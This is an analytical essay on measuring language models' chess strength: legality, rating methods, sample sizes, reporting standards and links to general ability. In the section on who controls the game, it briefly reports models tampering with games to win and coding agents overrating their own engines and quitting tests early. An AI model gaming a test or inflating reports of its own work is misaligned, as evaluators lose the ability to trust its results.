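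Playing a weaker but legal move is still better than forfeiting. Five combinations of model and mode played ChessArena games both with and without a list of legal moves, and all five had higher ratings with it, by 92 points on average. The real effect is probably larger, because most models couldn't play properly without the list, and Liu and colleagues didn't rate those models under both conditions. Even with the list, the best language model was rated 390 points below Maia-1100.

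A model could also misread the board and still happen to choose a legal move, so counting illegal moves misses some tracking failures. This happened in Liu and colleagues' Blindfold mode, where o3 was given a list of legal moves but not shown where the pieces were. It chose a legal move 98.4% of the time, almost the same as when it saw the position, but it found a top-three move in only 46.9% of positions, compared with 58.7% when it saw the position.

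When the harness supplies the position on every turn, misreading it is a smaller problem for reasoning models. In a separate task, Liu and colleagues named a square and asked which piece stood there and where it could move. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking identified every piece and listed its moves with at least 98% accuracy. But in the move-choice test, with the legal moves listed, they picked a top-three move in only 33% and 39% of positions. They may have lost track of the position while working out later ones, which neither task would detect.

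In LLM Chess, Qwen2.5-Max played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. It never forfeited, but it drew 29 games and lost the other. The games lasted 197 half-moves on average, just short of the limit of 200, so the model could keep making legal moves but never checkmated its opponent.

The Lichess-anchored list covers a much wider range of strength, and it suggests that the answer depends on the model. The harness allows one retry per move, and the list reports how often the first attempt was legal. Four models tested at high effort, with at least 30 games each, have the same figure, 99.7%:

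| Model, all at high effort | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1963 | 51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1430 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1148 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1072 | 62 |

Models that are equally good at making legal moves still span 891 points, so differences in legality can't explain that spread. Illegal moves also don't explain most of Gemini 3 Pro's drop at medium effort. At that setting, 95.2% of its first attempts were legal, so by the forfeit formula it would forfeit about 9% of 40-move games.

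The essay's claim fits the entries at the bottom of the list much better. Seventy of the 141 entries are rated below 400, the rating of a random player. A model could reach about 400 by choosing legal moves at random, so illegal moves must account for most of the shortfall. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, made a legal move on its first attempt 81% of the time and is rated −171. Many of these entries are older models, or newer ones with reasoning switched off.

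Illegal moves are the main limit on models that play worse than random. The strongest models lose mainly because they choose poor moves, so playing only legal moves would help them little.

### The newest scores

In mid-November 2026, the Lichess-anchored list had results for several recent models. It included GPT-6 Astra but not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model and effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first attempt |
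|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |

All five intervals overlap, so the order could easily change with more games. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, has almost the same rating as Gemini 3.1 Pro from February. Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort is rated only 1198, but that rating comes from one lost game and has an interval of 515 to 1881. The list also gives FIDE equivalents for its higher ratings, about 2130 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1760 for GPT-6 Astra. These come from a conversion based on survey data from human players, which may not work for language models.

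Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* lists Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as Game Arena's leaders in early 2026. No model had come close to such results a year before the mid-November list. The August 2025 ratings in *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025) include 1109 for o4-mini, 759 for GPT-4.1 and 667 for Claude Opus 4.

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of 55 models on Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles in July 2026, with a score of 64%. When the test came out seven months earlier, no leading model had reached 40%. The July score is from the first version of the test and has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points.

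GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 64% slightly overstates how well it compares with Epoch's five human players, because the positions they were given were harder than the full set. In October 2026, Epoch found that models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on those positions on average. With that adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 59%, below the two best players, who scored 75%, but above the player rated 2265, who scored 50%. The model is much less impressive in games, with a rating of 1587 at high effort on the Lichess-anchored list.

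## How should a chess evaluation be run and reported?

Most research on chess language models doesn't measure playing strength, and the papers that measure it use different methods. Of the 13 papers Frisoni and colleagues surveyed, only five estimated a rating. The other eight tested skills such as solving puzzles, keeping track of the pieces or producing legal moves.

Two of the five papers are new here. In one, Adam Karvonen trained a small language model on Lichess games. The other introduced the Transcendence models, which learned only from players below a set rating. Ruoss and colleagues appear twice in the comparison because they measured strength in two ways:

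| Work | Opponents | Games | Rating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen | Stockfish levels 0 to 5 | 1,000 per level | Elo |
| Transcendence | Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 | 100 per level | Glicko-2 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | People on Lichess | 174 in total | Glicko-2 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Other programs | 400 per pair | BayesElo |
| Monroe and Chalmers | One network | 1,000 | BayesElo |
| ChessLLM | Stockfish levels 0 to 2 | 100 per level | Elo |

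No two rows have the same opponents, number of games and rating method. Frisoni and colleagues conclude that readers can't fairly compare these ratings with one another or with Lichess or Chess.com ratings. Many papers also leave out the engine's settings, the hardware or exactly how they anchored the ratings, so others can't repeat the test.

### ChessLLM's rating

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, gave ChessLLM a rating of 1788. They updated the rating after each game but did not report *K*. Tang's performance rating for ChessLLM, based on the same match results, is 1530, which is 258 points lower. Frisoni and colleagues list Stockfish's level 1 at about 1468. Against level 1, a player rated 1788 should score 86%, and one rated 1530 should score 59%.

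The choice of *K* matters even if a player's strength never changes. Each result pushes the rating up or down by chance, and later results gradually pull it back. Once the effect of the starting rating has worn off, these fluctuations have a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{400\,K}{2\ln 10}} \approx 9.3\sqrt{K}$$

That is 29 points for *K* = 10 and 59 points for *K* = 40. Playing more games doesn't reduce it, because new results keep replacing old ones. A performance rating from 300 games has a standard error of about 20 points, which shrinks with more games.

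Fluctuations of this size probably can't explain the whole 258-point difference. The order of the opponents, or the ratings that Zhang and colleagues assumed for them, may also have contributed. Outsiders can't check this because, according to Tang, the team released neither its code nor its model.

ChessLLM also had up to ten attempts at each move. With one attempt, it produced a legal move 99.1% of the time. At that rate, it would forfeit about 30% of 40-move games if a single illegal move lost the game. Extra attempts can inflate puzzle scores when any correct answer counts. ChessGPT-Base solved 16% of Tang's mate puzzles with one attempt per position and 39% with ten. Tang argues that one attempt should be the norm, since a tournament player can't try ten moves and keep the best.

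### Match the measurement to the claim

Showing that a model plays like a person of a certain rating requires games against rated people. Frisoni and colleagues call this the gold standard, but warn that people who challenge an unknown bot may not be typical players. Ruoss and colleagues add that regular opponents might repeatedly exploit a weakness in a program that always plays the same moves. Limiting the number of games per opponent would reduce both problems.

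Games against engines compare a model with people only indirectly. Kolasani and colleagues note that o3's rating of 758 is above the average of 611 for 63 million Chess.com players. If the ratings assumed for the engine it played were 150 points too high, o3 would be about average.

A round robin with a few anchors is better for comparing AI systems. Every program plays every other, so the rating gaps between them remain useful even if the anchors' ratings are somewhat wrong.

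Testing tactical skill requires new puzzles that the models can't have seen, covering a wide range of difficulties. Lesort and colleagues used public puzzles, but included solutions of one to five moves and ratings from 400 to 2800. Each difficulty band needs enough puzzles to estimate accuracy within it. If 500 puzzles are split evenly into five bands, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points in a band where the model solves half.

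Ordinary positions are the best test of reliability, because most moves in a game aren't tactical puzzles. Testing a position also costs much less than playing a game. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a game with GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort often cost more than $15. At 40 moves per game, that is about 38 cents per move, so 1,000 positions would cost roughly as much as 25 games. The 25 games would give a rating with a margin of error of at least ±136 points, while the 1,000 positions would measure an 11% mistake rate to within 2 percentage points.

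Rare mistakes require larger samples. Distinguishing a 2% mistake rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 positions per model. The difference is worth measuring because mistakes add up over a whole game.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose a developer thinks a new language model is 50 Elo points stronger than the old one, and plans a match between them. The new model's expected score is 57.1%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 50-point difference. Statisticians call this second figure the power of the test. Ignoring draws, the required number of games is

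$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 380$$

where *p* is the expected score of 0.571. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Other gaps need these numbers of games:

| True gap | No draws | Half the games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 1,520 | 760 |
| 50 points | 380 | 190 |
| 100 points | 98 | 48 |

Draws reduce the number of games needed because they make results less variable. A 32-game match with no draws would have 80% power to detect only a gap of at least about 180 Elo points.

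If each model costs $15 per game, the 380-game match would cost about $11,400. Bhaskar and colleagues played 32 games per model and say they would have liked to play more. A small budget is a good reason to play fewer games, but the claim then has to be less precise.

The developer could instead have each model play anchors of about its own strength. This would take about 760 games per model, because both ratings would contain errors. That is four times as many games in total as a direct match, but only twice the cost, because engines are almost free to run. Both models would also get a rating on an existing scale, and the developer could use the same anchors for the next model.

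### How many puzzles are enough?

Suppose the new model solves 60% of puzzles and the old one 55%. If each model gets its own random set, detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 1,500 puzzles per model. With 100 puzzles each, the developer would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it. Each score would have a margin of error of about ±10 points, twice the difference between the models.

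Giving both models the same puzzles is more efficient, because only the puzzles that one solves and the other fails help to separate them. Suppose the new model alone solves 15% of the set and the old model alone solves 10%. About 780 puzzles are then enough to detect the 5-point difference. If those shares are 10% and 5%, the difference is the same but about 470 puzzles are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison whenever two models have answered the same questions, since it gains precision without requiring more questions.

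A language model may solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging several attempts at each puzzle reduces this noise. Miller gives a formula that assumes the chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Under that assumption, making four attempts instead of one at each of 100 puzzles would narrow the margin of error from ±10 points to ±7, and no number of attempts could bring it below about ±6. One attempt at each of 400 puzzles would give a margin of ±5 with the same total number of attempts as four at each of 100.

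Repeated attempts are more useful in a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in a model's answers usually causes more noise there than the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than single answers can.

Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. This changes the model's behaviour and can make the score less precise. At a temperature of zero, a model might always solve a puzzle it normally solves 60% of the time, and always fail one it normally solves 40% of the time. Its answers would then be consistent, but the score would depend more on which puzzles are in the test.

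Evaluators should also not treat related positions as independent. For one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independent questions. Positions from the same game can be similarly related, so evaluators should treat 1,500 moves from 50 games as 50 groups when calculating the standard error.

Another problem with leaderboards is that they make many comparisons at once. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally strong, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 5% threshold. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that corrects for this and handles paired and grouped results, if the evaluators kept the result for every question.

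### Openings and colours

For the 380-game match, the developer could choose 190 openings and play each one twice, with the models swapping colours. An opening that favours White then helps each model once. The two games share an opening, so the developer should analyse them as a pair.

Bhaskar and colleagues also swapped colours, but used only two openings, `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6` and `1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6`. Both are very common, so a language model has probably seen many games that begin this way, and its rating might be lower from less familiar positions. Ruoss and colleagues took their openings from a standard encyclopaedia of openings, which gives more variety.

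Karvonen's model shows why an evaluation should test a model as both White and Black. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates the model's rating at 2000 when it plays White and 1301 overall. It lost every game as Black, because a strong engine had always played White in its training games. A model that always loses as Black can't score more than 50% in a match where it plays each colour equally often, however weak the opponent is. Testing it only as White would have hidden the problem, even over thousands of games.

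### Choosing the opponents

Different anchors can expose different weaknesses. At low skill levels, Stockfish still searches deeply but is programmed to sometimes play an inferior move. If evaluators instead limit how many positions it can examine, it plays the best move it has found but overlooks more. Maia imitates human mistakes. A model good at punishing obvious blunders could get a higher rating against Stockfish at a low skill level than against the other two opponents.

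Bhaskar and colleagues used eight anchors. Four were versions of Stockfish limited to between 10 and 3,000 positions per move. Limiting positions instead of seconds keeps an engine's strength from depending on the computer's speed. The other four anchors were neural networks, including a Maia network that imitates players rated about 2200.

The eight anchors, rated from 1978 to 2865, were too strong for some of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 2071, played half its games against engines more than 500 points above it. Those 16 games provided only about 10% of the information about its strength, because it was almost certain to lose them. Its margin of error is therefore about ±177 points, compared with ±120 for 32 games against equally strong opponents.

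Evaluators can avoid this by having the model play a few games against a wide range of anchors, then concentrating on anchors within about 200 points of it. They should also calculate a separate rating from each anchor. If a model plays 100 games against each of two anchors and scores about 50% against both, chance alone could easily make the two ratings differ by up to 96 points. A larger difference suggests that the anchors' assumed ratings are wrong or that the model plays better against one style of play.

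### Who controls the game?

The harness should keep the official board, check every move and decide when the game is over. The model should only be able to submit moves, because models with access to a computer have sometimes won by tampering with the game instead of playing better chess.

Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, asked AI coding agents to build chess engines from scratch. A few of the 34 engines called an existing chess library instead of implementing the game themselves. The final rating alone would not have revealed this.

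The agents also overrated their engines, typically by 200 to 1,100 points compared with an independent tournament with five anchors. Acher and Jézéquel attribute this to too few games and very short time limits. Playing too few games should make some estimates too low and others too high, so it can't be the only cause of a consistent overestimate. An agent that stops testing as soon as a result looks good would also overrate its engine. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the number of games in advance.

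Rules for ending a game can change the result. Frisoni and colleagues stop games after 90 moves and let Stockfish's evaluation decide the winner, while Kolasani and colleagues call a game of 100 moves a draw. A model that reaches winning positions but can't deliver checkmate would get wins under the first rule and draws under the second. Rules on illegal moves also affect scores. When Frisoni and colleagues restricted their five best single-player models to legal moves, the average score against Stockfish's lowest level rose from 64% to 77%, a gain of about 110 rating points.

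### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret a chess score or repeat the test:

- the model's exact version, reasoning effort, temperature and token limit, and the date of the test
- what the model saw before each move, and which tools it could use
- the number of attempts per move, and the rules for illegal moves, timeouts and very long games
- each opponent's version, settings and assumed rating, and the rating pool that this rating comes from
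- the openings, and the wins, draws and losses against each opponent with each colour
- the rating method, including *K* and the starting rating if ratings change after each game, with a 95% interval
- the source, date, number and difficulty of the puzzles, and the scoring rule
- the full game records and the answer to every puzzle

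## What does skill at chess say about general ability?

Stockfish plays better than any person and can do nothing else, so playing strength alone doesn't indicate wider ability. Most language models, however, weren't built for chess. If one of these plays well, the skills it uses may come from its general training and may help it with other work.

### Why chess might be informative

A chess player has to keep track of up to 32 pieces, plan around the opponent's replies and avoid serious mistakes for perhaps forty moves. Writing a long computer program makes similar demands, since one early error can spoil everything built on it. Google makes this kind of argument for Game Arena. It expects games to test strategic reasoning, long-term planning and adaptation to an opponent, which it calls analogous to the thinking needed for complex problems in science and business. Google's announcement offers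 no evidence that models good at games are also good at such problems.

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) also consider chess an ideal test of reasoning, but think most chess evaluations of language models are too narrow. Their benchmark, ChessQA, has five kinds of task, including questions about the structure of the game, short tactics, judging positions and meaning. Separate scores are useful because a model that doesn't know how a knight moves could have the same low rating as one that misjudges a quiet position.

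Epoch AI describes the broader significance of chess as low. It runs its chess puzzle test anyway because the puzzles plausibly require spatial reasoning and planning, as video games do, and cost much less to run than video games. Epoch AI can also generate harder positions when models improve.

### What chess engines did to the argument

Early AI researchers expected more from chess. According to Ensmenger, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1973 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell had set the condition that the program should find good moves for the right reasons, by simulating human thought.

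Deep Blue didn't meet that condition. It used 480 custom chips to examine 200 million positions per second. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought," and compared the machine to an aircraft that flies without flapping its wings. Its strength surprised specialists too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling an introductory AI class a year earlier that computers were many years from challenging the best players.

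Ensmenger argues that computer chess produced many programs but few theoretical insights, partly because of competition. Faster hardware alone made minimax programs stronger, so researchers who wanted to win tournaments had little reason to study how people choose moves. The methods that won were of limited use for other problems.

John McCarthy blamed money as well as sport. McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, complains that tournaments and commercial chess machines both encouraged programmers to keep their improvements secret. *AI as Sport* then lists abilities that people use in chess and that programs would need for harder problems:

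- People consider only promising moves. Early programs did this too, but around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better, because the programs sometimes discarded good ones.
- People remember that a move failed in a similar position and ignore it unless something relevant has changed. An early Soviet program did this, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
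- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then consider how the parts interact.

McCarthy illustrates the last ability with an imaginary game on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play almost as well as on a normal board, but a program that always treats the position as a whole would have too many moves to search deeply. The 1989 proposal was to have programs solve the same critical positions and compare how many positions each examined. That would reward efficiency, which a rating doesn't measure directly.

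These criticisms fit AlphaZero less well. Ensmenger wrote several years before it appeared, when the best Go programs were still at the level of advanced amateurs. AlphaZero's training method worked for Go and shogi as well as chess, so work on games did eventually produce a more general method. But the network that learned chess could only play chess, and its rating did not measure any other ability.

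### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-4

In 2023, ranking language models by chess skill would have put GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct above GPT-4, which was more capable in general. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct earned its rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess, while Carlini found that GPT-4 couldn't finish a game without a few illegal moves. Ruoss and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because of its illegal moves.

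GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct wasn't perfectly reliable either. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) also estimated its rating at about 1750, but found illegal moves in 16% of its games. If a game has 40 moves and the errors are independent, about one move in 230 is illegal.

Carlini's experiments suggest that the model could play chess because it predicted how the text of a game record would continue. The prompt looked like the record of a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. Most published games are fairly good, so the likely next move is often a good one. When Carlini's prompt began with a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move, the model replied by moving its own king out. That is a terrible move, but people who face this opening online often reply the same way.

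Carlini also generated strange but legal games that led to the same positions as the puzzles. The model solved about half as many puzzles after these games as after the real ones. The strange moves may have led it to predict the moves of weak players, or it may have tracked the position less accurately. Either way, the score depended partly on how closely the prompt resembled an ordinary game.

Later tests suggest that other language models could play better than they seemed to. Willison (2024) reports that the blogger Dynomight found nearly every language model except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to be terrible at chess. Dynomight suspected that the chat format made them play worse. Given a better prompt with three examples of inputs and legal replies, GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4o is a different model from GPT-4, so this doesn't fully explain the 2023 result,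 but it shows that a low chess score can reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

### Strong at mathematics, weaker at chess

Language models have since become much better at chess, but they still compare more favorably with people in other subjects. Kolasani and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, where a score of 10 usually puts a student in the top 5%. At chess, the later o3 at low effort was only slightly better than the average Chess.com player.

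By the summer of 2026, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 94.6%, compared with 81.2% for human experts. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places the leading models above every human group it considers on an axis that combines scientific knowledge with advanced mathematics. At chess, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still about 500 rating points behind Queen, which relies on a specialised chess network.

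A specialised network can also be very small. The smallest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 9 million parameters. Its Lichess rating against bots was 299 points higher than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's, so it should score about 85% against the language model. The transformer can't write a sentence, so most of what a language model learns is unnecessary for playing at this level.

The gap in chess skill between language models and chess networks is weak evidence that language models reason badly. An excellent mathematician who had never studied chess would also lose to a grandmaster. Strong players have spent years on the game, and chess networks have trained on millions of positions. The gap mostly shows that general ability doesn't replace this kind of practice.

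### Do chess scores follow other benchmarks?

Chess scores could rise and fall with general ability even if chess requires practice. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer treated 39 language models as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. All 28 pairwise correlations among eight of the benchmarks were positive.

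Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and benchmarks in different subjects correlated nearly as strongly as those in the same subject. Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so tests of unrelated skills will be correlated if the models span enough years.

Kolasani and colleagues compared models' chess Elo ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The correlation was 0.686 with a p-value of 0.089, which implies only seven data points. With so few, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be absent or almost perfect.

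The seven points are also weaker evidence than results from seven different models would be. Only four models played the chess engine, so some of the points must be the same model at different reasoning efforts. More effort usually improves both chess and programming, which could produce a correlation even if the two had nothing else in common.

Kolasani and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that their test uses reasoning. It might instead reflect the fact that better models are better at most things. A partial correlation can separate these explanations by estimating how closely chess and programming would be related among models of equal overall capability:

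$$r_{cp\cdot g} = \frac{r_{cp} - r_{cg}\,r_{pg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cg}^2)(1-r_{pg}^2)}}$$

Here *c* is chess, *p* is programming and *g* is overall capability. Epoch found that its benchmarks typically correlate at 0.90 with its combined index of capability, so suppose programming does too. Controlling for overall capability would then reduce the correlation of 0.686 between chess and programming to 0.04 if chess correlates with the index at 0.75, but only to 0.63 if chess correlates with it at 0.50. Kolasani and colleagues didn't make this adjustment, so nobody knows whether their correlation would remain after it.

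The adjustment matters only for some claims. Chess skill can be a rough guide to a model's overall capability as long as the two correlate, even if the partial correlation is zero. But the claim that chess measures planning, and therefore predicts success at other tasks that need planning, requires a correlation that remains after the adjustment.

The capability index can't settle either claim in its current form. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists Chess Puzzles among the 59 tests used to calculate it, so chess scores would correlate with the index to some extent even if they were unrelated to scores on the other tests. A fair check would require recalculating the index without chess and comparing models released within a few months of one another.

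*A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* groups tests by how similarly models perform on them, starting with Epoch's data on 577 models and 50 benchmarks. Its author jokes that "chess puzzles are AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This hints that puzzle scores follow general performance, but comparing models of different ages could produce the same pattern.

"General ability" may also be several abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* finds that four axes predict benchmark scores better than one does. The axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, and the statistical model needed extra assumptions to produce these axes. But if the division is roughly right, chess skill could be a good guide to abstract reasoning but not to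 scientific knowledge.

### What if a lab trains on chess?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. One underlying ability may improve them all, which the article calls the "deep" explanation. Or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all, which it calls the "contingent" explanation. The article offers Anthropic's models as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because they were unusually good at practical computer tasks for their overall level but not at advanced mathematics.

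If the deep explanation is right, a lab could improve its model's chess only by improving the model generally, so the score would remain a good guide to general ability. But under the contingent explanation, the lab could add several hundred rating points by training the model on chess, without improving anything else. KinGPT, a tiny network trained on puzzles, shows that narrow training can produce a high puzzle score, although a large general model might learn something more widely useful from the same data.

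If every lab added the same amount of chess training, chess scores could still rank their models by general ability. But comparisons with older models would be misleading, because the newer models' ratings would include the effect of the training. If only one lab trained on chess, its models would look more capable than they were.

Labs have some reason to train models specifically for chess. When Google launched Game Arena, it wrote that the immediate challenge for language models was to close the gap with specialised engines. As a chess leaderboard gets more attention, labs gain more from training directly for it, and its scores become less informative about models that were not built for chess.

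A game that the labs can't prepare for would help show whether this has happened. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, in much the same format as Chess Puzzles, and Epoch keeps the game secret. If one lab's models did much better at chess than their mystery-game scores predicted, while other labs' models did not, chess training would be a likely cause. With 100 positions in each test, the difference between one model's two scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the comparison would need several models from each lab.

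*LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* tried something similar on a small scale, using familiar games and games invented for the experiment. GPT-5 scored 4 at chess and 4 at an invented game called Fantastical Chess, while people scored 5 and 4.5. This suggests that GPT-5 wasn't relying mainly on memorised chess, but the experiment was informal and the scores are coarse.

Even with a secret game, evaluators can't detect every kind of preparation. A lab that trained its models on hundreds of games might improve their scores on both chess and the secret game. To find out whether that training had made the models more capable in general, evaluators would need to test them on tasks that aren't games.
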